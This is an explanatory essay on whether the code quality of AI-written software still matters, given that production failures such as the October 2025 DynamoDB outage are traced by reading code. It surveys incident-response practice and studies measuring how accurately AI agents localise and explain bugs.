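# Does the quality of AI-written software matter if production bugs are still diagnosed by reading code?

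## The argument about code quality and the terms it uses

Programmers use "code quality" to mean how clear and well organized source code is, source code being the written instructions for a program. Good code has accurate names, short functions, little repetition and a structure that lets a newcomer find the part that does a given job. The usual argument for code quality was that other programmers would later have to read the code to extend it or work out why it had failed. Since 2025, AI systems have taken over much of the writing, and some teams have stopped reading the code they release. Programmers now disagree about whether the old standards still serve a purpose.

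People on one side of the argument think clean code only ever helped human readers. They point out that an AI agent does not tire and will keep searching a tangled program until it finds the part it has to change. Once agents do all the reading, they argue, all that matters is whether the software works. Their slogan, "source code is the new assembly code", appears in *What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, a post on John D. Cook's blog. Assembly language is a notation close to the processor's raw instructions. Programmers once wrote it by hand, but today programs called compilers produce it from more readable languages, and hardly anyone looks at it. People on this side also talk of "dark" software factories. According to Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026), the phrase comes from manufacturing, where robots can work in unlit buildings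 because they do not need to see.

The comparison with compilers is loose in one respect. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, expects line-by-line reading to end for most code, but notes that an agent does not reliably give the same answer twice, so nobody can certify it the way engineers certified older code generators. Trust has to come from the checks around the agent instead. (Osmani helps build a coding tool, and is open about it.)

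The other side points out that people sometimes have to debug source code when software breaks, and that auditors may have to read it for compliance. Clear code also saves agents from reading a lot of irrelevant material, which the post on Cook's blog lists among the reasons to care about quality. *In the age of AI coding code quality still matters*, an article from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, bases its case on precision, arguing that requirements and documents go out of date, so the code is the only reliable record of what a system does today. Its author also expects an agent that works in a messy codebase to copy the mess and make it worse.

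### How much code goes unread

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read, edit and run code over many steps. Given a fault report or a feature request, the agent searches the program's files, edits them, runs the tests and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the shared codebase. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) cites a dataset of close to a million pull requests that agents opened in under a year. The harness is the program around the model that supplies it with data and tools and carries out its actions. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on Martin Fowler's website, describes the harness as an attempt to make explicit what experienced developers know, and one that can only partly succeed.

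According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity, not value.

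A small team at OpenAI banned hand-written code. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes how three engineers, later seven, directed the company's Codex agent for five months and produced about a million lines of code and some 1,500 merged pull requests. Team members may review changes but do not have to, and other agents do nearly all the reviewing. StrongDM, which makes security infrastructure, forbids people to review code, according to McCarthy (2026) in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*.

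These are enthusiasts, and two of the three companies sell coding agents. Ordinary practice looks different. In *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, Kerner (2026) reported in November on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, sponsored by a vendor of review tools. 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail, and another 11% mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. At 47% of the respondents' organisations, agents review their own code. So in late 2026, developers usually seem to look at a change, get the gist and approve it. A gap can build up this way between what a team understands of its software and what it needs to understand to work on it, which some engineers call comprehension debt.

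*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that humans made about 83% of the later changes to files that agents had created.

### External and internal quality

Production is the live system that users depend on, as opposed to a developer's machine or a test environment. An incident is a failure or degradation in production that needs a response. Engineers investigate incidents using telemetry, the records a running system makes about itself: logs (dated lines of text about single events), metrics (numbers over time, such as the error rate) and traces (the path of one request through the programs that handle it).

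Two other terms apply before release. A specification states what the software should do, in prose, examples or formal logic. A test runs the software, or part of it, on a chosen input and checks the result against the expected one.

External quality is how well software behaves for its users, which covers its correctness, speed, security and reliability. Internal quality, or maintainability, is how easily someone can understand and change the code. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) defines maintainability as how well code can be modified and extended over time.

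The two can come apart. Suppose an online shop looks up each customer's discount in a database, and the owners have decided that if the lookup fails the customer should pay full price, because that is better than losing the sale. Here are two ways to write it in the Python language:

```python
def discount(customer):
    try:
        return database.discount_for(customer)
    except Exception as error:
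        log.error("Discount lookup failed for %s: %s", customer, error)
        return 0
```

```python
def discount(customer):
    try:
        return database.discount_for(customer)
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

Both functions return the customer's discount when the lookup works and zero when it fails. They have the same external quality, because customers pay the same price under either version and a test that compares return values will pass both or fail both.

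Now somebody renames a field in the database, every lookup starts to fail, and regular customers complain about their bills. With the first version, an engineer who opens the logs finds thousands of lines showing the failed lookup and the database's error message. The second version leaves only a zero, which could mean that the customer has no discount, the database was down, or a field name no longer matches. To find out which, someone has to find the function, notice that it discards errors, and then reproduce the failure.

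A team could ban that particular fault with a simple rule, but most poor internal quality is more diffuse. *What is the quality of software that AI writes?* describes one developer's work, mostly in Python, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 5.6. The developer complains of functions with ten to twenty arguments, near-identical helper functions in different files, and an agent that will let a single file grow past 10,000 lines. The agent commonly wrote two to three times as much code as the job needed. In one session it produced a few hundred lines in half an hour, and the developer then spent four hours prompting it to make them shorter and simpler. The post warns against generalising from one developer's experience, but its examples give a fair idea of what people mean by poor internal quality, and a user of the finished program might never notice any of these faults.

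Anthropic draws the same distinction when it defines good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. The company can judge whether Claude's code works by tracking how often staff correct Claude or take over from it partway through a task, a rate that had fallen steadily for a year. It has to rely on staff opinion to judge how easy the code is to understand and build on, and staff do not all agree. Many thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal to it by mid-2026.

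### The argument from production bugs

The defence of internal quality that starts from failures in production has four premises:

1. Some defects reach production, whatever the testing.
2. Preventing a recurrence requires an explanation of the failure.
3. The explanation requires reading code.
4. Poor internal quality makes that reading slower or less accurate.

Therefore internal quality matters, even in software whose code nobody reads while it works.

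The conclusion leaves open how much code quality matters, which depends on how often failures need an explanation and how much disordered code slows diagnosis or makes it less accurate. Other reasons to want clean code, such as audits and the ease of adding features, would still hold if this argument failed. There is a separate objection to each premise.

The claim that some defects always get through matters more when coding is faster. *Superhuman AI coding still makes software worse* (2026) calculates the number of defects as the number of changes times the share that are defective. For human teams, it puts that share at anywhere from 5% to over 30%, based on survey figures from the firm DX. If 10% of a team's changes are defective, going from 100 changes a month to 400 raises the number of defective changes from 10 to 40. The team would have to cut the rate to 2.5% to keep the number at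 10. Those who would give up reading code answer that better checking before release can lower the rate. Agents can write tests that people never had time for, review every change, and in some cases help to prove that code meets its specification. Anthropic reviewed past incidents on its claude.ai service and estimated that an automated reviewer checking each change before release would have stopped about a third of the bugs responsible.

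In *Coding is NOT solved*, Ewerlöf (2026) links preventing a recurrence to having an explanation by arguing that nobody can be responsible for what they do not understand, and that understanding lets people fix a system when the AI fails. The reply is that a team can often do without the explanation. It can undo the release that caused the trouble, or discard the faulty code and have an agent regenerate it from the specification. For Osmani, how soon an industry can stop reading its code depends on how much it takes to check work that nobody read and to undo the failures that the checks miss. *Maintainability in the age of coding agents* objects to regeneration because it replaces code that has held up under review, users and production loads with code that has not yet been tested by any of them.

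Ewerlöf lists four kinds of software that people can use without reading the code: personal tools, proofs of concept, throwaway automation, and deliberately weaponized AI. The first three tolerate failure well, unlike software in finance, aviation and healthcare. Ewerlöf would scale the effort spent on understanding code to the risk.

If the code is the only reliable record of what a system does, as the Thoughtworks article claims, then any investigation of a bug has to end with reading the code. The usual reply is that this is true, but agents can do the reading. Anthropic describes a case from its own operations in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer set Claude to work on the live incident with some text and access to the computers. Claude worked through the running jobs, tested one environment setting at a time, isolated the obscure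 debugging flag that triggered the crash, reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that such work normally takes two to three days. Much of it was experiment rather than reading, so some explanations may come from outside the source code. Where the cause is in the code, though, an agent still has to read it. The argument then depends on whether disordered code hinders agents as it hinders people.

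A programmer who writes code by hand has the whole context in mind, but someone who receives an agent's code has to rebuild that context. The programming site threedots.tech warns that readers get overwhelmed and miss bugs while doing this. The counterargument is that agents can follow badly named and duplicated code through as many files as necessary, faster than any person could.

Lopopolo's team has given up human reading of code about as fully as anyone, but it does not rely on that tolerance. It found agents most effective where the code had strict boundaries and a predictable structure, so automatic checks enforce naming conventions, limits on file size and a fixed order of layers in each part of the program. Before the team automated the clean-up, its engineers spent every Friday removing what they called "AI slop". The team accepts that the code does not always suit human taste, as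 long as it is correct, maintainable and legible to the agents that will work on it next.

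## How a production failure is traced to its cause

Surfing Complexity's *dear researchers* (2026) distinguishes incident response, which aims to return a failed live system to health as quickly as possible, from debugging, which aims to find the source of the problem and fix it permanently. Responders will undo a change just because it went live around the time the trouble began, which is much weaker evidence than someone debugging would want.

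The work from first alert to verified fix falls into seven stages:

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Must anyone read code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Metrics, health checks, complaints from users | An alert with a symptom and a start time | No |
| Mitigation | The alert, a list of recent changes | A service that works again | Usually not |
| Localisation to a service | Traces, metrics, a map of which services call which | The name of the failing service | Usually not |
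| Localisation to code | Logs, error reports, the source code that was running | A short list of suspect functions | Yes |
| Explanation | The suspect code and the order of events | An account of how the defect produced the symptom | Yes, if the cause is in code |
| Fix | The explanation | A changed program or setting | Yes, if the program changes |
| Verification | The fix and a way to reproduce the failure | Evidence that the failure has gone | Not always |

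Real investigations do not keep to this order. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's procedure as detection, triage (finding the right team), diagnosis and mitigation, with the last two often happening at the same time. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) also lists diagnosis before mitigation, and ends with a postmortem, a written review of the incident. O'Reilly's *Generic mitigations* argues for mitigating first where possible, because users continue to suffer while engineers investigate, and the time needed to understand a problem is very hard to shorten.

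### Restoring service without reading code

A failure can be detected without knowing how the program works internally. Chen and colleagues describe a Microsoft monitor that raises an alarm when more than 4% of a service's calls to other services fail over a one-hour period. People report the failures that no monitor covers. At Microsoft, engineers and customers reported 38.3% of incidents in generative-AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services.

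The common mitigations also work without anyone looking inside the program. A rollback restores the previous version. A failover sends traffic to a healthy copy of the system elsewhere. Adding capacity gives an overloaded service more machines.

Microsoft researchers counted how often each remedy worked in *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (2022), a study of severe incidents in a large cloud service. Satarin (2023), in slides on the same paper, gives the figures for 152 incidents in Microsoft Teams, the company's chat and meetings product. Engineers ended 22.4% of them with a rollback and 21.1% with a change to infrastructure such as added capacity or a failover. They fixed a configuration setting in 13.2% and fixed code in 7.9%. So nearly 80% of the incidents ended without a fix to code or configuration. (A Microsoft article, *Towards Highly Reliable Services with AIOps* by Wang, Bansal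 and colleagues, applies the 80% only to incidents that code or configuration bugs caused, but the arithmetic in the slides makes it a share of all incidents.)

Code bugs were nonetheless the largest single cause, accounting for 41 of the 152 incidents (27.0%). Engineers mitigated only 12 of the 152 by fixing code, so at least 29 of the code-bug incidents were mitigated another way. One reason is that fixing code or configuration by hand took significantly longer than rolling back. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in Microsoft's generative-AI services, where code bugs caused 21.5% of the severe incidents they examined and code changes made up 7.6% of the fixes.

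These figures describe incidents from before agents wrote much code. Both studies also left out incidents without a proper account of the cause, about 35% of them in the Teams study. An engineer may well have looked at some code before deciding to roll back. Still, most of these incidents ended with remedies that don't require anyone to understand the defect.

Rollback has limits, though. *Failures and Fixes* (2020) describes a responder who restored the previous version of a system and found that it seemed broken too. The faulty release had left bad data in a cache, a store of recently used results, and the old version was reading it. The responder gave up on the rollback. Another engineer in that study thought a change was safe to undo because it was the only one in its release, and said that undoing it would have been harder in a release with many others. *PRAXIS* (Cui, Krishna and colleagues,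 2026) cites the Teams study for an estimate that about 24% of incidents are not resolved by restarts, rollbacks or added capacity. For those, someone has to diagnose the fault before the service can recover.

### Why an unexplained defect comes back

A mitigation often leaves the defect in place. After a rollback, the faulty change is still in the shared codebase, and the next release will carry it back into production unless someone removes it. Restarting a program that slowly uses up memory frees the memory, but the program then starts using it up again. A team could throw away the faulty code and have an agent rewrite it, but without knowing what went wrong, they can't tell the agent what to avoid.

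After a rollback, the team at least knows which release to suspect. An old defect triggered only by a rare coincidence is harder to trace, because there may be no recent change to undo. In October 2025, a defect of this kind caused a large outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing and storage to other companies.

### The DynamoDB failure of October 2025

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Late on 19 October, programs could no longer connect to it in AWS's Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* attributes the failure to a race condition, a defect that appears only when two processes happen to act in a particular order.

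Programs find DynamoDB by name, and the domain name system (DNS) turns the name into the numerical addresses of machines. Those machines change constantly, so AWS automated the updates. A program called the DNS Planner regularly produces a new plan of which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans to each endpoint, meaning each name at which the service accepts requests. The three copies work independently so that the failure of one cannot stop the others. In outline, an Enactor does this (the sketch follows AWS's description and is not the company's code):

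```python
def apply_plan(plan):
    if plan.number <= newest_applied_plan():
        return                           # do not go back to an older plan
    for endpoint in endpoints:
        set_addresses(endpoint, plan)    # may have to wait and retry
    delete_plans_much_older_than(plan)
```

Each line looks sensible. That night the following happened:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, and began working through the endpoints. It met unusually long delays and had to retry several of them.
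2. The Planner meanwhile went on producing plans. Another Enactor picked up a much newer one, applied it quickly to every endpoint and started its clean-up.
3. The slow Enactor now reached DynamoDB's regional endpoint and wrote its old plan over the new one. It had made its check long before, and did not make it again.
4. The clean-up deleted the old plan because it was many generations out of date. By then that plan was the live one, so every address for the endpoint disappeared.

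The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying further plans, so operators had to repair it by hand.

The failure began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. By 12:38 a.m. engineers had identified DynamoDB's DNS state as the source of the outage, and by 1:15 they had used temporary measures to reconnect some internal services. They had restored all the DNS information by 2:25, and customers regained access over the next fifteen minutes.

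EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, took until 1:50 the following afternoon to recover. The system that manages its physical servers has to renew a lease on each one, and many leases had lapsed during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, that system tried to renew so many at once that the attempts timed out, and the retries made the queue longer. AWS had no established procedure for this. After trying several remedies, engineers cleared the queues by limiting incoming work and restarting selected machines, which are ordinary mitigations that don't require looking inside the software.

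An engineer could see from telemetry that connection errors began at 11:48, that all of them occurred on attempts to reach one name, and that the DNS record for that name was empty. That is enough to know what to restore. If the Enactors kept records of their actions, the engineer could also see an old plan replace a newer one and then vanish. (AWS does not describe the records its engineers used.) But even a complete list of events would not explain how the old plan got through, because the system had a check to stop old plans from replacing newer ones. To explain that, someone has to know that the check runs once, before the slow part of the work, and that the clean-up goes by a plan's age without testing whether the plan is in use. An engineer who designed the system might remember this, but anyone else would have to get it from the code or from a document that still matched the code.

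Restoring the addresses did not fix the race, and another slow Enactor could have emptied the record again. So AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide, and committed to fixing the race and adding protections against incorrect plans before switching them back on. Without an explanation of the failure, AWS would have had little basis for deciding what to turn off or for how long.

### Where an error appears and where it starts

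In most failures, some part of the program reports an error, often with a stack trace, which lists the functions that were still running when the error occurred. These functions are often the wrong place to start looking for the cause, even though they are the natural choice.

*INQUEST* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Kafka, a system that stores and passes on streams of messages. Kafka had wrongly marked a disk as offline. The stack trace pointed to functions that had tried to write to a file after something else had closed it, but those functions were correct. The fix was in a different file, `LogManager.scala`, which had let Kafka delete a message log while it was still writing that log to disk.

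This happens because a program usually detects a bad state some time after creating it. One function stores a wrong value or closes a file too early, other functions run, and eventually one of them cannot continue. Programmers put error messages where the program can detect a problem, which may be far from where the problem began. Sehgal and colleagues collected 38,001 resolved bug reports from 27 open-source projects, and 49% of the reports mentioned none of the files that the fix later changed. The changed files are only a proxy for the cause, since a fix can also change other files. Even so, an engineer who only searched the code for names in the report would start in the wrong place about half the time.

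### Following a log line back to the defect

*CLEW* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for the defective function. It uses a description of the problem, the logs and a copy of the source code, and does not need to reproduce the failure.

Tracing a failure begins with indexing the code. The index lists every statement that can write a log message or raise an error, and a graph records how functions connect, mainly which functions call each other.

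CLEW then matches each event in the logs to the statements that could have produced it. If a stack trace gives a file and line that exist in the source, the match is certain and scores 1.0. An ordinary log line often has only its text, with details such as customer numbers filled in. For these lines, CLEW compares the fixed words of the message with those of each logging statement. The score is their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words in both together. For example, if the fixed words of a message are "discount lookup failed for", a logging statement with the same four words scores 1. A statement with the words "price lookup failed for" shares three of five distinct words and scores 0.6. CLEW keeps the weaker match as an alternative because several parts of a program may log nearly the same message. If a function discards an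 error without logging it, CLEW has no line to match.

Next, fixed rules select the events that look relevant to the reported problem. CLEW gives a language-model agent the functions behind the latest of these events, up to three, as starting points. The agent can list a function's callers and the functions it calls, read their code, search the repository and look up where a variable may get its value. CLEW instructs it to work backward from the symptom to possible causes, using at most 40 tool calls. The agent then submits a list of suspect functions, with a confidence for each, and a chain of steps from the symptom to the proposed cause. CLEW ranks the functions by confidence and attaches the related log lines.

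Bai and colleagues tested CLEW on 192 cases using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. In 150 real issues from 25 Python projects, the function CLEW ranked first was one that the fix had changed in 77.3% of cases. The figure was 72.0% for LocAgent, an earlier agent that explores a graph of the code without matching log lines first, but the difference is not statistically significant. The other 42 cases came from faults that the researchers planted in Apache Airflow, a program for scheduling data-processing jobs. CLEW, LocAgent and a simpler tool called Agentless each ranked the faulty function first in 97.6% of these. CLEW took 60 seconds per case, compared with 219 for LocAgent, at about the same cost.

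The researchers also tested CLEW with parts removed. When they ranked the matched functions directly, with no agent to read the code, the right function came first in only 20.0% of the real issues. When they kept the agent and removed the matching, CLEW still scored 75.3%, not significantly worse than the full system. The agent's own searching and reading therefore accounted for nearly all of CLEW's accuracy. On the Airflow faults, it reached 92.9% from a written description without the log files, so those cases are a poor test of how much logs help.

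The distance between the reported error and its cause mattered more. CLEW was right the first time in 91.9% of cases when the logs pointed directly at a function that the fix changed, but in only 62.2% when it had to follow one or more links through the code. The two groups contain different bugs and may differ in difficulty for other reasons, but the drop is consistent with the hard part being tracing an error from the code that reports it to the code that causes it.

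### What source code adds to telemetry

CLEW and LocAgent both read source code, so comparing them cannot show how much the code contributes. Other experiments come closer to measuring this by withholding or limiting the code.

*COCA* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a failure in MapReduce, a system that spreads large computing jobs over many machines. A job failed just after a user submitted it, and the log showed a suspicious clean-up of the job's working files. The code showed that the clean-up was the last step of another race, and the only step in the log. The user's machine had submitted the job and immediately requested a progress report. The manager program had not finished setting the job up, so it returned nothing. The user's machine took the empty answer to mean that the job had been removed, and deleted the files that the manager was still reading.

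COCA matches log messages to logging statements, much as CLEW does, and then reconstructs the path the program probably took between them, including calls from one machine to another, which ordinary code analysis tools tend to miss. Li and colleagues tested it with OpenAI's GPT-4o on 106 bug reports from five distributed systems. Given the report and a few worked examples, the model named exactly the right components in 32 cases. When it also had the code COCA retrieved, it did so in 50. That number fell to 41 when a general search for similar-looking code replaced the log matching, and to 37 when the reconstructed paths were left out. It also fell to 37 when COCA followed calls one level further than the default, apparently because the extra code was mostly irrelevant.

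Cui and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They set up 30 incidents in a live test system made of many small services, with faults modelled on real outages. PRAXIS, their agent, first uses a map of the services to choose where to look. It then moves through each suspect service's code along a program dependence graph, which links blocks of code when one calls another, passes data to it or decides whether it runs. At each step the model sees only the current block and its neighbours. The researchers compared this with the same agent given whole code files, and with the same agent given no code. The model was GPT-5-Codex, and the figures cover the faults in code and configuration:

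| What the agent had | Named the faulty service | Explained the fault correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry only | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| Telemetry and whole code files | 59.2% | 32.7% |
| Telemetry and the dependence graph | 73.9% | 61.5% |

For bugs in a service's internal logic, the agent with telemetry alone named the right service every time but explained the fault correctly in only 20% of runs. With the dependence graph, it explained the fault correctly in 80% of runs.

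In one of the incidents, a damaged database returned empty results, and the service that recommends products kept retrying without logging anything. The only outward sign was slowness. The agent named the slowness itself as the cause when it had no code, but with the graph it found the retry loop, saw that the loop depended on the database and traced the fault to the database's storage.

Giving the agent more code did not always help. When a service expected data in a different format from the one it received, providing whole files lowered the share of correct explanations from 40% to 25%, though with so few runs the drop could be chance. Cui and colleagues observed that the agent tended to focus on code that looked wrong but was unrelated to the failure. They also chose most of the faults because the cause lay in code or configuration, which favours an agent that can read code. PRAXIS cannot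 handle races like the one behind DynamoDB's failure.

Sehgal and colleagues gave a smaller model, with 27 billion parameters, increasing amounts of code on a sample of 1,000 bug reports. Given only the names of files and folders, in 52.7% of cases the model's first choice was a file that the fix had changed. With a shortlist of files and the names of their functions, that rose to 60.8%. INQUEST, the full system, reads the files themselves and reached 67.1%. Reading the files may not account for all of that last gain, because INQUEST also uses records of past fixes and follows a longer procedure. Every run included the logs, so the study doesn't show how much they contributed.

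INQUEST directly addresses the problem in the Kafka example. The model examines one file at a time and classifies the code there as causing the bad state, only detecting it, or unrelated to it. If it classifies the code as only detecting the state, ordinary software looks up the function's callers and gives the model up to two more files to examine. Over 26,544 reports, INQUEST ranked a changed file first in 68.6% and a changed function first in 53.8%. The same model, allowed to use the same tools in any order, ranked a changed file first almost as often (67.9%), but a changed function first in only 39.8%.

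GPT-4o and GPT-5-Codex are well behind the models of late 2026, so the absolute scores for COCA and PRAXIS are out of date. The scaffolding around the model may also matter less now. The dependence graph nearly doubled GPT-5-Codex's rate of correct explanations compared with whole files, but CLEW's log matching made little difference to a newer model that could search for itself. That model still searched and read source code, though, and none of these results suggests that an agent can diagnose a defect in the code without reading it.

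### From explanation to verified fix

An agent's explanation is a hypothesis until someone tests it. Bai and colleagues automatically checked whether the steps in CLEW's explanations were linked in the code and cited events from the logs, but not whether the explanations were true. An explanation can connect real functions and log lines and still identify the wrong cause.

Responders can verify a mitigation fairly easily by watching the error rate fall and stay down, but a fix is harder to verify. Engineers usually reproduce the failure, apply the fix and check that the failure no longer happens. With a good test, this requires no further reading of code, but designing the test depends on the explanation of the failure. For the DynamoDB race, a few days without a failure in production would prove very little, because the defect caused harm only when there was an unusual delay. A useful test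 would pause one Enactor after its check, let another apply a newer plan and begin its clean-up, and then let the first continue.

AWS also announced new tests for EC2, whose recovery had failed under load. The tests will run the process that renews the server leases, so that engineers can catch any later change that breaks it.

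## How accurately AI agents diagnose failures

An AI agent's accuracy at diagnosis depends heavily on what it has to find. In some tests it looks for one wrong line in a ten-line program, and in others for the failed part of a system with dozens of services. The best current scores range from about 56% to almost 100%, partly because of the tasks and partly because of how researchers mark the answers.

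### Short programs with one wrong line

In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) took 144 correct solutions to programming puzzles from the website LeetCode and made 610 faulty versions. Each version had a single change to one line: a number off by one, a plus sign for a minus, a reversed comparison, the wrong variable, or a constant in place of the proper result. The correct solutions had a median length of 8 lines for easy puzzles, 11 for medium ones and 19 for hard ones.

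The agent saw the puzzle's description and the faulty program, and was told that the program contained exactly one bug. It had to name the line without running the code, and any line of the faulty statement counted as correct. In October 2026, OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6 Luna found 98.2% of the bugs, the open model Qwen 3.8 found 98.8%, and GPT-6.1 Sol found 99.9%.

Much of the credit belongs to the puzzle descriptions. The function below, adapted from one in the study, should return the largest profit available from buying a share on one day and selling it later:

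```python
def max_profit(prices):
    best, lowest = 0, float("inf")
    for price in prices:
        best = max(best, price + lowest)
        lowest = min(lowest, price)
    return best
```

The plus sign should be a minus. Anyone who knows that the function computes a profit can see this without running it. A reader who didn't know that would have no reason to suspect the line, because Python accepts it and another program might correctly add two prices. The description gives the agent a complete specification to check each line against, and the program is short enough to read in full. The agent also knows from the prompt that there is a bug, so it doesn't have to work out whether the code is at fault. None of this was true of the DynamoDB failure, which was caused by timing.

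The researchers also rewrote the programs in five ways that left their behaviour unchanged, partly so that models could not rely on having seen the published solutions. Some of the rewrites resembled bad code, but replacing every variable name with a single letter made no significant difference, and neither did making the programs about five times as long with dead code, pointless conditions and irrelevant comments. When the researchers restructured loops and wrapped conditions in double negatives, Luna and Qwen lost between 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points. In about 70% of their new errors, they wrongly identified a harmless double negative as the cause. GPT-6.1 Sol stayed at 99.9% across the rewritten programs. This gives some support to the view that agents tolerate ugly code, although in programs this small an agent never has to use names to decide which file to open.

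A debugger pauses a running program so the user can step through it and inspect its values. On the rewritten programs, a prompt that urged the agents to use a debugger raised Luna's accuracy from 96.7% to 98.8% and Qwen's from 97.9% to 99.2%. It also multiplied the three models' use of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, by 14.7 to 27.0. When the researchers made the tools optional, the agents opened the debugger in at most 6.2% of runs. They more often ran the program on a few inputs, or just read it, and still got most of the benefit.

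In CLEW, the same GPT-6.1 Sol picked the right function first for only about three-quarters of real issues, although a function is a larger target than a line. This is probably because the agent had to search a whole repository and worked from a description of the problem instead of a specification.

### Recorded incidents

Agents are hard to compare on live failures because no two failures are alike. Researchers instead record the telemetry around a failure whose cause they know, usually because someone injected it, and ask agents to find the cause in the recording. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, pooled eight public collections of such recordings into a benchmark called RCAtlas and selected 90 cases. Many come from demonstration applications such as online shops and a ticket-booking service.

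These applications run on Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a group of machines and restarts programs that fail. In each case the agent receives telemetry from the failure and from a normal period before it, and a list of the system's components. A component may be a service, a pod (one running copy of a service) or a node (a machine). The agent returns a ranked list of the components it suspects caused the failure.

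The main score is PR@1, the share of cases in which the first name on the list is a true cause:

PR@1 = cases whose first answer is a true cause ÷ all cases

An agent that names the right component first in 78 of the 90 cases scores 86.7%. Later names on its list don't affect the score, and a case with no answer counts as wrong. Choosing components at random would score 5.5%.

Bi and colleagues compared three simple harnesses with five specialist agents from earlier research. In the simplest harness, a program selects evidence by fixed rules and sends it to the model in a single call. The second lets the model query the telemetry as a database, using SQL. The third, OpenAI's Codex, writes and runs its own analysis code. The specialist agents follow investigations their designers laid out in advance, with set procedures, fixed stages or several models in different roles.

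On three mid-tier models, the simple harnesses averaged between 65% and 77%, and the specialist agents between 16% and 53%. Statistical methods with no language model scored between 6% and 39%. The researchers also ran the simple harnesses on stronger models. The table gives PR@1 in percent, with a dash for combinations that they did not run:

| Harness | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
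|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 60.4 | 60.0 | 75.6 | 74.4 | 82.2 |
| SQL queries | 68.5 | 71.1 | 78.9 | 84.1 | – |
| Codex | 68.9 | – | 85.6 | 87.0 | 86.7 |
| Best specialist agent | 54.4 | 46.7 | 63.3 | – | – |

With Codex, three rather different models score within two points of each other, and each gets its first answer wrong in about one case in seven or eight. Some of these errors may be due to the recordings rather than the models. In at least three cases the recordings have problems, such as a fault that left almost no trace. The researchers could not afford to test Anthropic's Fable and Opus models or Google's Argon.

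One of the 90 cases shows how a fixed procedure can miss the answer. In a demonstration shop, a misconfiguration disconnected the inventory service's address from the pods that should have answered it. Every call the shopping-cart service made to that address failed. Inventory reported no errors because it had stopped receiving requests, so the errors all appeared in cart. The decisive evidence was a line in cart's log, "Connection refused (inventory:9090)", which appeared 43 times in the period before the failure and 609 times during it.

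FoA, the best of the specialist agents on average, picks a procedure that matches its description of the fault. It described this fault as a "microservice incident" and so picked a general procedure with no step for reading logs. After one round of that procedure, it named cart as the cause. All three simple harnesses, using the same model, named inventory. Codex needed seven commands. The third compared every metric before and during the failure, and its output already showed the refused connections. The two statistical methods that Bi and colleagues traced through the case looked for metrics that had risen. Inventory's request count had collapsed, so it ranked second to last among 373 metrics.

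This case puts FoA at a slight disadvantage. Its designers assumed an alert that names the type of fault, but Bi and colleagues withheld that information because it would have revealed the answer. FoA also scored higher than any simple harness on the 12 cases from the same source (72.2%, against 66.7% for Codex). The example therefore shows how a rigid procedure can fail, but not that rigidity explains the specialists' lower scores overall. The researchers suggest giving the model such procedures as optional guidance, and note that removing the restrictions from one specialist agent would test the explanation directly.

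Repeated runs can give different answers. Luna with Codex scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three attempts at the same 90 cases. When Luna worked as an agent, its results were inconsistent on about a third of the cases, which it solved in some attempts but not in others. For GPT-6.1 Sol, that share was 7% to 8%. This inconsistency matters in an incident because a responder may act on the first answer. Sol was quick with SQL queries, taking 45 seconds and costing about eight cents per case.

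### What happens under a stricter scoring rule

Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) also uses recorded Kubernetes incidents, 59 in all, but scores answers more strictly. The agent has to submit the smallest set of components that independently caused the incident. An attempt scores zero if it misses any true cause. Otherwise, its score is the number of true causes divided by the number of components the agent named. Each model attempts every incident three times, and the headline figure is the average.

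This table applies the two rules to some invented answers. In the first three rows, a network policy (a setting that controls which programs may connect) causes an incident by blocking traffic to a shop's front end. In the last row, the same incident also has a separate cause, an exhausted memory quota.

| True causes | Agent's answer, in order | PR@1 | ITBench-AA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network policy | Network policy | 1 | 1 |
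| Network policy | Network policy, front end, cart | 1 | 1/3 |
| Network policy | Front end, network policy | 0 | 1/2 |
| Network policy, memory quota | Network policy | 1 | 0 |

PR@1 suits an engineer who wants to know where to look first. The stricter rule is closer to what a team needs if the agent will act on its own diagnosis, because each extra name could lead to an unnecessary change to a working part, and a missed cause would leave the system broken.

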